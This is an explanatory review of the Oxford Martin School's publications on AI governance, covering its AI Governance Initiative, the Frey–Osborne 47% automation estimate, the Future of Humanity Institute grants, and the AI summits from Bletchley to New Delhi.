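# Oxford Martin School news and opinion pieces on AI governance

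## What does the Oxford Martin School publish about AI, and who writes it?

The Oxford Martin School, a research school of the University of Oxford, funds work on large global problems such as climate change, disease, food supply and the effects of new technology. Its website carries news about that work and articles by the researchers. The subjects have included artificial intelligence (AI) since at least January 2015, when researchers at the School were writing about how to keep future systems safe. Since September 2023 the School has also had an AI programme, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which studies how governments can regulate AI and what technical tools they would need.

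James Martin, a writer and consultant on computing, founded the School in 2005 as the James Martin 21st Century School. The School's *About Us* page describes his founding gift as the largest in Oxford's history. In 2009, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Martin School* page, Martin set a $50 million matched-funding challenge. Thirty donors took it up, and their money helped to create 19 new programmes. The School took its present name in autumn 2010.

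The School now has more than 30 programmes, which it chooses by open competition and funds for a fixed term. In the round that closed in February 2026, the School's *Opportunities for research funding* offered between £250,000 and £1 million over two to five years, with no set theme. Each bid needed at least two applicants from more than one Oxford department. The School asked whether the problem is of global significance, whether the research is of the highest standard, whether it will change anything outside academia, and why the School should pay for it rather than another funder. Applicants also had to explain how the work would continue after the funding ended. The terms vary a little between rounds. The School's *Call for high-risk, high-reward research ideas in 2024/25 funding round* (2024) set lower minimums of £100,000 and one year.

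The School sets no theme, so the mix of subjects depends on which proposals win. In October 2025 it chose four programmes from more than 60 ideas: climate and child health, the allocation of scarce medicines, the forecasting of technological change, and alternatives to prison. *New programmes focus on AI threats* (2024) announced a programme on detecting attacks against AI systems alongside one on used car batteries and one on digital tools for pandemics. As a result, pieces on AI governance appear among others on wildlife trade and food prices. The School chooses programmes partly for the impact they promise outside academia and uses its website to display that impact, so its news about a programme is also publicity for it.

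### How much of it is about AI

The Oxford Martin School publishes little about AI, judging by the headlines and summaries in dated copies of its news index. In a copy of 3 December 2026, two of the 13 items on the newest page are about AI. One is about a new programme on ultrasound scans of unborn babies, and the other is about a paper from the Initiative on who will get the best AI agents (software that acts on a person's behalf). Another page of the same date has two AI items out of 12, both blog posts by members of the Initiative, and a page of older items has none out of 12. A copy of 18 November 2026 also has two out of 12, though eight of those 12 items reappear in the December copies.

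Five more pages, all in copies dated 3 November 2026, contain 60 items going back to autumn 2024. Four of these items concern AI. Two treat it as a tool for research on infectious disease, one announces the programme on attacks against AI systems, and one covers a meeting the Initiative held in New Delhi. The remaining two pages, one mostly on food, health and conflict and the other mostly on climate, food and energy, mention AI at most in passing.

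By contrast, the page for autumn 2023, in a copy dated 25 April 2025, has five AI items out of 12, four of them about work and jobs rather than governance. A page from around January 2017, in a copy dated 17 November 2025, has one AI item out of 12, about the use of the School's research in a White House report.

In a copy of the School's home page from 16 November 2026, one of the 15 featured stories of impact is about AI governance, but most of the outside press coverage collected there is about AI.

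### The Initiative and its people

The School announced the Initiative on 4 September 2023, in *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023), along with a programme on climate rules and another on recovering metals from volcanic plumes. The Initiative's stated aim was to anticipate the risks of AI and help decision-makers write national and international regulation that reduces those risks while keeping the benefits.

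Robert Trager and Maike Osborne lead the Initiative together. Trager is a social scientist who works on international relations and on the regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. According to the Initiative's *Robert Trager* profile, he regularly advises governments and companies. The profile also lists him as International Governance Lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a separate research organisation, and as a senior research fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Osborne is a professor of machine learning. The School's current pages use the name Maike Osborne, while the Initiative's *About* text and many older publications use Michael Osborne, so a search for earlier work needs both names.

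The programme has a machine-learning specialist as co-director, which fits its second line of work, which it calls technical AI governance. The Initiative's *Technical AI Governance* page defines this as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. In practice, this means finding where a rule is needed, testing whether a proposed rule would work, and building ways for an authority to enforce it. The Initiative does some of this research itself and funds doctoral students in computer science and engineering to do more. Seven joined in autumn 2025, according to its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). Fazl Barez, the Initiative's Technical Director, leads this work and, with Trager, runs the Technical Safety & Governance Lab in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science.

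The Initiative has few paid core staff, and most people on its staff list are affiliates, many with a main job elsewhere. "Oxford research" in a headline may therefore mean work led by someone employed outside the university. The School credits the paper on AI agents to research led by the Initiative. The newsletter names Matthew Sharp, a research affiliate who works at the consultancy Access Partnership, as lead author on *Agentic Inequality*, an earlier paper on the same question. This is not improper, but anyone who cites such work should take the authors and their employers from the paper, not the news item.

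The Initiative has its own website, which carries the newsletters, the staff list and the research papers. It also repeats some of the School's news items, sometimes under a different date.

### Four kinds of text

The news index labels each entry "News" or "Blog". A news item is an unsigned report by the School on its own research, events, grants or staff. A blog post is usually a signed opinion piece, though older ones have "opinion" in their web address instead. The Initiative's page on the School's site lists both kinds without these labels under the heading "News", so *Flying blind into the AI age*, an opinion piece by Osborne and Barez, appears among reports of events. Readers there have to look for a byline to tell the two kinds apart.

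The opinion pieces carry a disclaimer. In *Artificial intelligence* (2015), Anders Sandberg explained why he had signed an open letter calling for research on beneficial AI. He was then at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford institute on humanity's long-term prospects that began in 2005 with money from the School. A notice under his article states that it "does not necessarily reflect the position of the Oxford Martin School" or of the university, and that any errors are the author's. Barez's *AI robots can go rogue* ends with the same wording, so the disclaimer was still in use in 2026. It is therefore correct to write "Sandberg argued" rather than "the Oxford Martin School argued".

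Barez's article first appeared in The Conversation, a website where academics write for a general audience, and the School republished it under a Creative Commons licence. The original is the better version to cite.

Impact stories are the most promotional of the four. The one on AI, the School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), dates from 30 January 2026 and credits the Initiative with four achievements:

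- shaping debate on AI governance at the UN and in the EU, the UK and the US
- turning research into regulation, through affiliates who hold senior posts in the EU's AI Office, in Britain's AI Safety Institute and in work on international standards and codes
- strengthening international coordination on AI safety
- helping to set the agenda of the global AI summit, through an official preparatory meeting in India

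None of the four claims includes the name of a law, a clause or an official whose mind the research changed. The claim about codes has some support elsewhere. The AI Standards Hub, a British project on technical standards, lists Marta Ziosi of the Initiative as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A member of the Initiative therefore had a hand in the drafting, but this doesn't show whether the Initiative's research altered the text. The claim about the summit is weaker. The host government recognised the event as official, but that falls short of showing that the event set the summit's agenda. In its own account, written soon after the meeting, the School only predicted that the findings would feed into the summit.

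### A news item beside its source

In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the second most senior official in the US Department of Justice, spoke at an Initiative event in Oxford. The School covered the speech on 15 February in *US Deputy Attorney General launches AI criminal justice initiative* (2024). The department put her prepared text online as *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, so readers can check the School's report against it.

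The School's article on Monaco's speech quotes her accurately. It leads with the launch of Justice AI, a series of consultations with civil society, academia, science and industry about how AI would affect the Justice Department's work. It includes her description of AI as perhaps "the sharpest blade yet", her list of dangers (bias, child abuse material, digital authoritarianism, easier crime), her worry about elections, and her closing lines. It also mentions a discussion that isn't in the official text, held after the speech with Aaron Maniam of the Blavatnik School and moderated by Sam Daws.

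The School's item left out most of the policy. It doesn't mention Monaco's announcement that prosecutors would, where they could, seek stiffer sentences for crimes that the misuse of AI had made significantly more dangerous, much as American courts already punish crimes committed with a gun more heavily. If the sentencing rules fell short, the department would seek to change them. The item also doesn't mention that she put AI at the top of the list for the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which enforces export controls on advanced technology. It omits her account of how the department was already using AI, such as to trace the source of opioids and sort the more than one million tips that the public sends the FBI each year. It also omits her promise that the department would stress-test any system before using it to identify a suspect or support a sentencing decision.

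Even on Justice AI, the School's news item left out that Monaco had given it six months and said it would inform a report to President Biden by the end of the year, details that would let a reader follow it up. Someone who read only the news item would think the event was a thoughtful talk about risks and a listening exercise, and would not learn that a senior prosecutor had announced a harder line on sentencing.

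The U.S. Department of Justice went ahead with Justice AI. Later in 2024, in its *Update on Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco's Justice AI Convenings*, the department described a sixth meeting, with privacy and consumer groups, and earlier ones with members of the European Parliament and with corporate compliance executives. It published the promised report, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice*, on 3 December 2024. The report covers surveillance and identification, forensic analysis, predictive policing and the scoring of defendants' risk, and in it the department thanks the participants in six Justice AI roundtables. The report would have existed without the roundtables, because Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already required it. The department also drew on a public call for comments and on regular exchanges with federal, state and local agencies.

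The report had little time to take effect before Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, describes a turn in federal policy towards AI dominance and lighter regulation, but still recommends the report as a resource. The department has since moved Monaco's speech and the update on the meetings to an archive, with a warning that the information may be out of date. The School's list of news about the Initiative has no later item on any of this.

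### Two dates for one item

The School's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) covers the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting held in May 2024. The School dates it 11 June 2024, but the Initiative's copy, which has almost exactly the same words, is dated 6 November 2024. June is surely right, because the item opens with a remark about a busy May, which would be odd in November. British readers take 11/6 as 11 June and American readers take it as 6 November, so the most likely explanation is that a person or a program swapped the day and month when the item moved from one site to the other.

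No such swap explains the conflicting dates for the New Delhi meeting. The School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* (2025) is dated 5 October 2025, and the Initiative's version is dated 14 November. The meeting cannot have taken place on 14 November, because the Initiative's newsletter had already described it on 12 November. The School's date fits its index, which runs from newest to oldest and lists this item directly below an announcement of 10 October. But 5 October is only the date of publication. Neither site gives the date of the meeting, and a writer who needs it will have to ask the Indian co-hosts, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation.

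The School's date is therefore the one to cite for both items. The Initiative's copy of the Seoul item is still worth opening because it ends with a pointer to the research paper behind Trager's proposal, and the School's version has no such pointer.

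## What did the School's earlier pieces say about AI risk and jobs?

The School's earlier writing on AI dealt mainly with long-term risk and with jobs, and both subjects go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, and directed the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which the School funded from 2011 to 2015. The programme's researchers studied how powerful technologies might develop over the next 30 to 50 years and how society should prepare. The School's piece *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* highlights two results: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller on the dangers of machines far more capable than people, and a 2013 paper on jobs and computers by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and Maike Osborne.

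According to the School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, direct funding of FHI ended in 2012. The School continued to fund it through the Programme. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, put the direct grants at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and the Programme's at £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, a slightly shorter period than the School gives. Together, the grants made up about 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016.

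The School still described the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as part of itself in 2015, but FHI's administrative home was the Faculty of Philosophy. According to FHI's closing statement, the Faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its staff blamed bureaucracy, and Sandberg recalled that it once took 308 emails to get a small, already approved grant into FHI's account.

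The journalist Tom Ough reported a more mixed story in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A former colleague called FHI uncooperative, and a senior researcher who resigned in 2021 wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 came to light. He apologised, and the university suspended and investigated him, then concluded that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom told Ough that the university had attributed the closure to a lack of capacity to manage FHI and denied any link with the email. Oxford gave Ough only a general statement, so most of the detail comes from FHI's side.

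### Sandberg's case for safety research

In an opinion piece of 22 January 2015, Sandberg defended an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The letter followed a conference in Puerto Rico in early January, and Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The copy now online, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October, months after the letter was announced. The signatories wanted more research on making AI systems reliable and good for society. They included Bostrom, Osborne, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and leading academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

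Sandberg began with the word "useful", which AI researchers usually apply to systems that do a task well, such as translating or driving. A system can do its task well without having a good effect on the world. Cheap translation helps the people who need it, but it may also put translators out of work and spread errors. He then discussed high-frequency trading, which can amplify financial risk, and surveillance, which can concentrate power. Learning algorithms can also absorb discriminatory assumptions that nobody can inspect.

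Sandberg then turned to much more capable systems, which he thought would bring the most serious risks. They would make it easier to achieve goals, whether their users' or their own, but their capability wouldn't restrict them to goals that are "sane, moral or beneficial". He stated this in a sentence without arguing for it. Bostrom argued for it at greater length in *Superintelligence*, where he called it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's capability and its goals are independent.

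Sandberg wanted the work to start early because the problem is hard and few people were working on it. He also thought some changes could happen too fast for anyone to write careful policy after they began. His examples were unemployment of 50%, a sudden jump in what technology can do, copying human brains into computers, and systems that improve themselves.

Sandberg ended with an argument aimed at sceptics, that better ways of controlling complex, adaptive systems would be worth having even for someone who doesn't fear superintelligence or human extinction. This is the most persuasive part of the article, since trading algorithms already exist and go wrong. But it supports a weaker conclusion, because research that makes a trading system safer might do little to control a machine that can outthink its makers. He partly conceded this when he noted a gap between people working on far-off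 theoretical problems and people working on present ones, though he suspected that each group could learn from the other.

Sandberg used these arguments to ask for different research priorities. He did not propose a law, a regulator or any limit on what companies may build. The article is good evidence that researchers at the School were arguing for AI safety research in early 2015, but it is not an early call for regulation.

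### Two grants and what came of them

Four days after the letter's release, Elon Musk promised $10 million for research of the kind the signatories wanted, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Some of this money went to Oxford. The School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) announced on 2 July that FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk would share £1 million from the Future of Life Institute. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, supplied the funds. The award was the largest in a round worth nearly $7 million, which drew nearly 300 applicants.

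The two universities were to set up a joint centre on AI policy. The School said the grant would allow FHI to become the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI, and by December it wrote that FHI already was. Neither item includes a staff count or a comparison with other institutes.

In their project summary, the applicants promised to develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact. The early results were more academic. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, listed three papers: one by Bostrom on openness in AI development, a draft by Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb, and one by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. There were also two workshops. In an article on the same page, apparently from 2018, Jade Leung, a researcher on the team, admitted that the team still lacked sufficiently "robust and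 concrete policy recommendations for the near term".

The grant's most lasting product was the Governance of AI Program, which grew out of the joint centre, started in 2017 and became FHI's largest team. It left the university in 2021, according to Sandberg to escape the Faculty's restrictions, and is now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, where Trager also has a post. By the time Ough wrote in 2024, Ord had moved to the School and was working on AI governance there.

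The second grant was ten times larger than the first. On 4 December, the School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, funded by the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Cambridge would house the centre, with Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, as partners. Bostrom expected the money to let FHI "significantly further scale up" its own research. Ian Goldin, then the School's director, expected "major strides" on a vital issue.

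The centre opened in October 2016 with core funding for ten years, according to Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Counted from the opening, that funding ran out in October 2026. The centre outlived FHI, and since November 2023 it has belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The institute's July 2026 news includes an item about its members at an EU scientific panel. The centre's subjects have spread well beyond smarter-than-human machines. *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, from the University of Cambridge, mentions automated warfare, feminist AI and AI's effects on democracy, and includes an appeal for donations.

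### Where the 47% came from

The School's best-known work on AI is about employment. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. Sandberg, in his history of FHI, called the number "misunderstood" because other writers have so often repeated it without its conditions.

Frey and Osborne started by sorting 70 occupations by hand, with help from a group of machine-learning researchers. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. Then they took nine ratings for each occupation from a US Department of Labor database. The ratings measure three things that they thought machines would still find difficult:

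- handling objects, especially in cramped or cluttered places
- creativity, measured by originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence, such as negotiating, persuading and caring for people

Next they trained a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, to find the pattern linking the ratings to the labels. The model gives each occupation a score, f, and turns it into a probability:

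P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero means a 50% chance, and higher scores bring the probability closer to 100%. Frey and Osborne ran the model on 702 occupations and called those above 70% high risk and those below 30% low risk. Based on 2010 employment figures, 47% of workers were in high-risk occupations, 19% in medium-risk ones and 33% in low-risk ones. Most jobs in transport, office support and factory production came out as high risk. Jobs in management, teaching, healthcare, science and the arts were mostly low risk, and better-paid occupations generally had lower risk.

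So the 47% is the share of people in occupations above a cutoff that Frey and Osborne chose, and it would change with a different cutoff. To test their model, they trained it on half of the 70 occupations, had it classify the other half, and repeated this 100 times with different halves. It scored about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. That is a good result, but it only shows that their labels were consistent with the ratings. If the experts were wrong about what computers could do, the model would have learned their mistakes.

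Frey and Osborne also said they had made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Cheap labour, regulation or political resistance could slow automation, and they left out any new jobs that might appear. Their timescale was "perhaps a decade or two", which runs to about 2033. The Khaleej Times' *The AI revolution will change work. Nobody agrees how* pointed out that in 2023 American unemployment was at record lows and the old headlines looked badly wrong. Low unemployment counts against the headlines, but it doesn't refute an estimate of what machines could do in principle. That estimate is hard to refute anyway because its date is so loose.

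### Tasks or whole jobs?

The main objection is that machines take over tasks, and most jobs consist of many tasks. The same article, as the NZ Herald printed it, uses radiologists as an example. Reading scans is one of about 30 tasks in their job, and a program that does it well still can't counsel a patient. Three years after the Oxford paper, researchers at ZEW, an economic research centre in Mannheim, made a similar estimate based on the tasks people do at work, and put the share of jobs at high risk at about 9%.

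The gap between 47% and 9% comes largely from how the estimates treat differences between people with the same job title. Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. A critic in the New Statesman argued that this led them to "wildly overestimate" the risk, because the work of a teacher or a lathe operator varies much more between workplaces than the government's ratings suggest. The critic added that computer experts are poor judges of what computers will be able to do alone.

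Frey and Osborne gave part of an answer in the 2013 paper, which is that employers can redesign work to suit machines. Engineers put barcode stickers on the floor of Amazon's warehouses, for example, so the robots didn't have to learn to see their way around. A firm might likewise give the few tasks that are hard to automate in ten jobs to one person and automate the rest, which a count of today's tasks would miss. The ZEW figure is still the better guide to jobs as people now do them. The 47% is closer to an upper estimate, which assumes that employers are willing and able to reorganise.

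### What changed in 2023

Ten years on, after the arrival of ChatGPT, Frey and Osborne wrote a new paper that kept their three obstacles but narrowed them. The School covered it in *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts*. Frey now thought that AI might replace people in many virtual settings, so machines could potentially do tasks that people can do remotely. Social skill still offered protection, but mainly in person. In creative work, AI could recombine existing ideas but not make conceptual leaps, and in the physical world it made too many mistakes for high-stakes jobs such as driving.

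Frey and Osborne offered no replacement for the 47% estimate. Fortune (2023) reported that they were holding off because generative AI still needed "a human in the loop". In 2013 they thought low-paid, less educated workers faced the greatest risk, but by 2023 they expected less skilled workers to gain the most, since AI could bring a poor writer up to average. They thought established creative professionals might face more competition and lower pay.

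In September 2023 the School covered a study under the headline *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* (Frey, 2023). The Oxford Internet Institute, where Frey also works, covered the same study under a title saying that widespread job displacement was unlikely. A week later the School published a gloomier item, *Oxford Martin School researchers explore Generative AI's impact* (2023), about a different report written with the bank Citi. It described a greater potential to displace jobs and widen inequality, and faster disruption, than in earlier waves of technology.

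Frey and Osborne (2023) followed with their own opinion piece on 2 October, *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*. They gave three reasons to expect slower progress without a major breakthrough. Developers had already used much of the internet as training data, and AI-written text would spoil what was left. Chips would stop improving at the old rate around 2025. Training also used a great deal of energy. They suggested a tax on data to push developers towards systems that learn from less of it, much as an early tax on oil might have favoured the electric car.

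This forecast now looks wrong. AI systems kept improving quickly through 2025 and 2026, and agents can now work through long software tasks without a person prompting each step. The remark that generative AI is "not yet an automation technology" was reasonable in 2023 but is now out of date.

The effect on jobs is less clear. AI tools were "not the big job killers that some have feared", according to a comment published by the University of Oxford (2025) in February, and demand for chatbot development and machine-learning work had grown. But in the underlying research, on an online marketplace for freelancers, demand for writing and translation had fallen by 20% to 50% compared with the expected trend, and demand for novices had fallen too. Freelance work is easy to cut and is all done remotely, so it would show the effects of AI before most other jobs, and a fall there can't simply be scaled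 up to the whole economy. Still, the fall fits Frey's warning about remote tasks, and the drop in demand for novices casts some doubt on the prediction that the less skilled would gain most.

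## What do the pieces argue about AI summits and international rules?

Two months after the Initiative began, the British government hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. Much of what the School has since published on international rules concerns that summit and the three that followed it:

- Bletchley Park, November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain launched an AI safety institute, and Yoshua Bengio took charge of an international report on the science.
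- Seoul, May 2024. AI companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.
- Paris, February 2025. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.
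- New Delhi, February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed a non-binding declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, and companies made two voluntary commitments.

The summits' focus changed over time. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, singles out the Bletchley summit for taking seriously the possibility that companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The Paris and New Delhi summits gave more attention to investment, access and everyday uses. The Initiative's main argument about the summits is that they should keep frontier AI at their centre.

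### The disagreement over Bletchley

The University of Oxford's *Expert comment* of November 2023 collects the reactions of 15 academics to the first summit. Trager, one of the more positive, credited Britain with "real leadership" and pointed to the safety institutes, Bengio's report and China's presence. He thought the most important achievement was probably the agreement that AI poses security risks as well as other risks to society. He also welcomed the recognition that governments need to monitor AI systems both during development and after release.

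Trager was less satisfied with progress on rules. Governments had not agreed which standards should be international or which institutions should oversee them, and nobody had clearly taken on the job of brokering an agreement.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the summit's results "a step in the wrong direction". He argued that researchers had spent a decade studying the harms of existing AI and working out remedies, and that a summit about frontier AI effectively ignored that work. He didn't want governments to use frontier AI "as an excuse to avoid regulating" well-established harms. Lulu Shi, who lectures in education, gave the example of surveillance, which already punishes people from marginalised groups. The philosopher Carissa Véliz saw no progress at all in agreeing that AI is risky. She thought President Biden's executive order of the same week did more,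 and that Britain should start by regulating AI at home.

The charge of neglect applies more to the summit's emphasis than to its declaration. John Tasioulas, another philosopher featured on the same page, complained that the declaration stretched "safety" to cover human rights, development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun". Mittelstadt's more serious point was that discussion of future systems was taking the place of law. The later summits are a partial test of this. Paris and New Delhi moved away from frontier AI, but binding rules on present harms still did not follow. The focus on frontier AI was therefore probably not the main obstacle to such rules.

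Trager's verdict has also held up only in part. The agreement on security risks, which he valued most, had largely dropped out of the official texts by 2026. His hopes for Bengio's report have come closer to being met. He wanted it to play the role for AI that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) plays for climate, only faster. The UN now has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio, which presented its first annual report in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

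### An international reporting regime

At the Seoul summit, Trager called for an international reporting regime under which AI developers and compute providers would report large-scale AI activity to authorities. This was one answer to the question of oversight that the Bletchley summit had left open. The Oxford Martin School covered the proposal in its June 2024 item on the Seoul summit.

A national authority sees mainly what happens in its own territory, but AI development can involve several countries and companies. A developer could exploit this to avoid one country's rules. Trager argued that common international reporting would help authorities detect such attempts. They could also compare developers' own accounts with reports from compute providers.

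Trager conceded two difficulties. The first is confidentiality, since cloud customers don't want their provider to tell a government what they are doing. He suggested that providers report only metadata where possible, such as how much computing a customer bought, rather than the customer's data or code. He also suggested privacy-preserving techniques, which let someone check a fact without seeing the information behind it. Providers already have technical and legal ways to detect crimes such as unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, and he thought they could build on these.

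The other difficulty is national security, for which Trager accepted that some countries might need exceptions. This remedy is weaker than the compromise on metadata, much of which providers need anyway to bill their customers. A national security exception could exempt some of the most consequential projects, and each government would want to decide how far its exception went. The School's item also doesn't cover how large a project would have to be before it was reported, which body would receive the reports, or what would happen if a country with many data centres stayed out. The item is useful for the idea and Trager's reasons, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's research is a better source for a worked-out design. The Initiative's *International AI Governance* page lists a July 2025 publication on how states could verify that others are keeping an agreement, and any reporting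 regime would also need that kind of verification.

By late 2026 governments had introduced parts of this, mostly for developers:

- The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes a set amount of training compute. Developers of these models must also report serious incidents. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses by 16 months.
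- California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.
- The US federal government relies on voluntary access. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give it up to 30 days with a model before release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.
- The G7 has a reporting framework for AI developers, which grew out of its Hiroshima AI Process and which it updated in May 2026. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the G7 leaders' own texts in June didn't mention it.

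The EU's rules come closest to Trager's proposal, because a single authority receives notifications covering 27 countries. But none of these measures makes compute providers report on their customers' AI work, and none combines the reports of the EU, the United States and China. The United States was closer to the proposal when Trager spoke than it is now, because Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports from developers of the largest models and from companies with very large computing clusters.

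### Geneva in 2024

The School's item on Seoul also covers AI Governance Day, which Trager moderated in Geneva the same month. The day was part of the AI for Good Global Summit, which is run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communication technology. It was not part of the AI summit series, although the headline calls both events "key summits". The Initiative helped the ITU plan the day. Digital ministers, academics and civil society groups discussed how to turn principles into working international governance, with inclusivity, fairness and safety as the themes. The School reports no decision or recommendation from the day, so the item is mainly evidence of the Initiative's access to the UN.

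The UN has since become a more direct alternative to the summits. In July 2026 it held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also in Geneva, and invited all 193 member states. It received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments ranked help building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The same split appeared in the preparations for the New Delhi summit.

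### What the New Delhi dialogue asked for, and what the summit delivered

In 2025 the Initiative held a closed-door dialogue, "Science, Safety and Society", in New Delhi with Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. The guests included Ajay Sood, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser; Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's IndiaAI programme; and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft India sent people too. The Oxford Martin School later wrote that the visit had cemented the Initiative as a "neutral scientific voice".

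Participants in the first of three panels, on international governance and safety, wanted safety and accountability to keep pace with innovation. They also wanted global institutions to reflect the needs of emerging economies, including problems that others tend to overlook, such as caste bias. The second panel, on inclusion, called for local applications in health and farming, new ways to pay for them, shared infrastructure, and standards that suit poorer countries. Speakers on the third panel, about work, pressed for retraining, social protection and long-term planning. The meeting closed with a call for stronger multilateral cooperation.

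The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) reproduces the text that came out of the summit the following February and lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Other counts range from 88 to more than 90. On retraining, the endorsers took note of voluntary principles and a guide to workforce development. They also took note of a voluntary charter for spreading access to AI. The declaration contains nothing on social protection or caste, and it doesn't use the words "safety" or "accountability". Its passage on secure and trusted AI relies on "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and unspecified policy frameworks.

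*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two separate commitments by companies, one to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and the other to test systems better in neglected languages and cultures. The second partly meets the dialogue's request for standards that suit poorer countries. Russell told Nolan that it was "a good sign" to have any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

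So the dialogue's requests on skills and access were met fairly well, in voluntary form, but those on safety were met poorly. The dialogue doesn't deserve credit for the results on skills and access. Speakers at its opening session were already describing a summit about people, planet and progress, so India had apparently chosen the themes by then. This is another reason to doubt the School's later claim that the dialogue helped to set the agenda.

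*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, compares the New Delhi summit with earlier ones. Unlike the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, New Delhi's does not refer to frontier AI, and the company commitments were much milder than Seoul's. But the Seoul commitments had limited practical effect, since several of the companies still had not published the safety plans they promised. IAPS also reports that Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, explicitly rejected global governance of AI. His position helps explain why the New Delhi declaration has so little substance. So does the range of countries that endorsed it, which included the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, since those five would agree to little about dangerous technology.

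### A plan for the series

The Initiative had anticipated some of this. In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) set out a plan for the summits in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. The memo has 30 authors, including Trager, Bengio, two people at Google DeepMind and five at institutions based in China. According to a note, not all 30 agree with every recommendation.

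They thought the first two summits had worked for three reasons: no other forum focused on the most capable systems, the meetings were frequent enough to keep up pressure, and having national leaders there pushed companies to act. They also thought the summits depended too much on the host. Each host chose the guests and the subject to suit its national priorities, there was no settled way to choose the next host, and future hosts might know less about AI safety than Britain did. Other forums were also competing for attention.

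The authors' criticism of the summits is more convincing than their praise. Henry de Zoete, one of the four lead authors, ran Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and co-led its negotiations for the Seoul summit, so he was partly assessing his own work. The authors also credit the summits with strengthening safety teams inside AI companies but give no example.

They considered three options for the scope of the summit series. It could deal only with governing frontier AI (their term is "advanced AI"), as at Bletchley. It could add the benefits of those systems, as at Seoul, or take in wider subjects such as culture and the future of work, as the Paris summit was about to do. The first option might seem too negative, and the last might draw the talks into arguments about subjects such as social media.

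They proposed splitting the meeting into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of governments would negotiate on frontier AI, with the leading companies taking part, possibly as observers. In Track 2, many more countries could join to discuss how AI can serve the public. They accepted that a small group would look like a rich countries' club, but they thought a universal meeting would struggle to agree on anything concrete.

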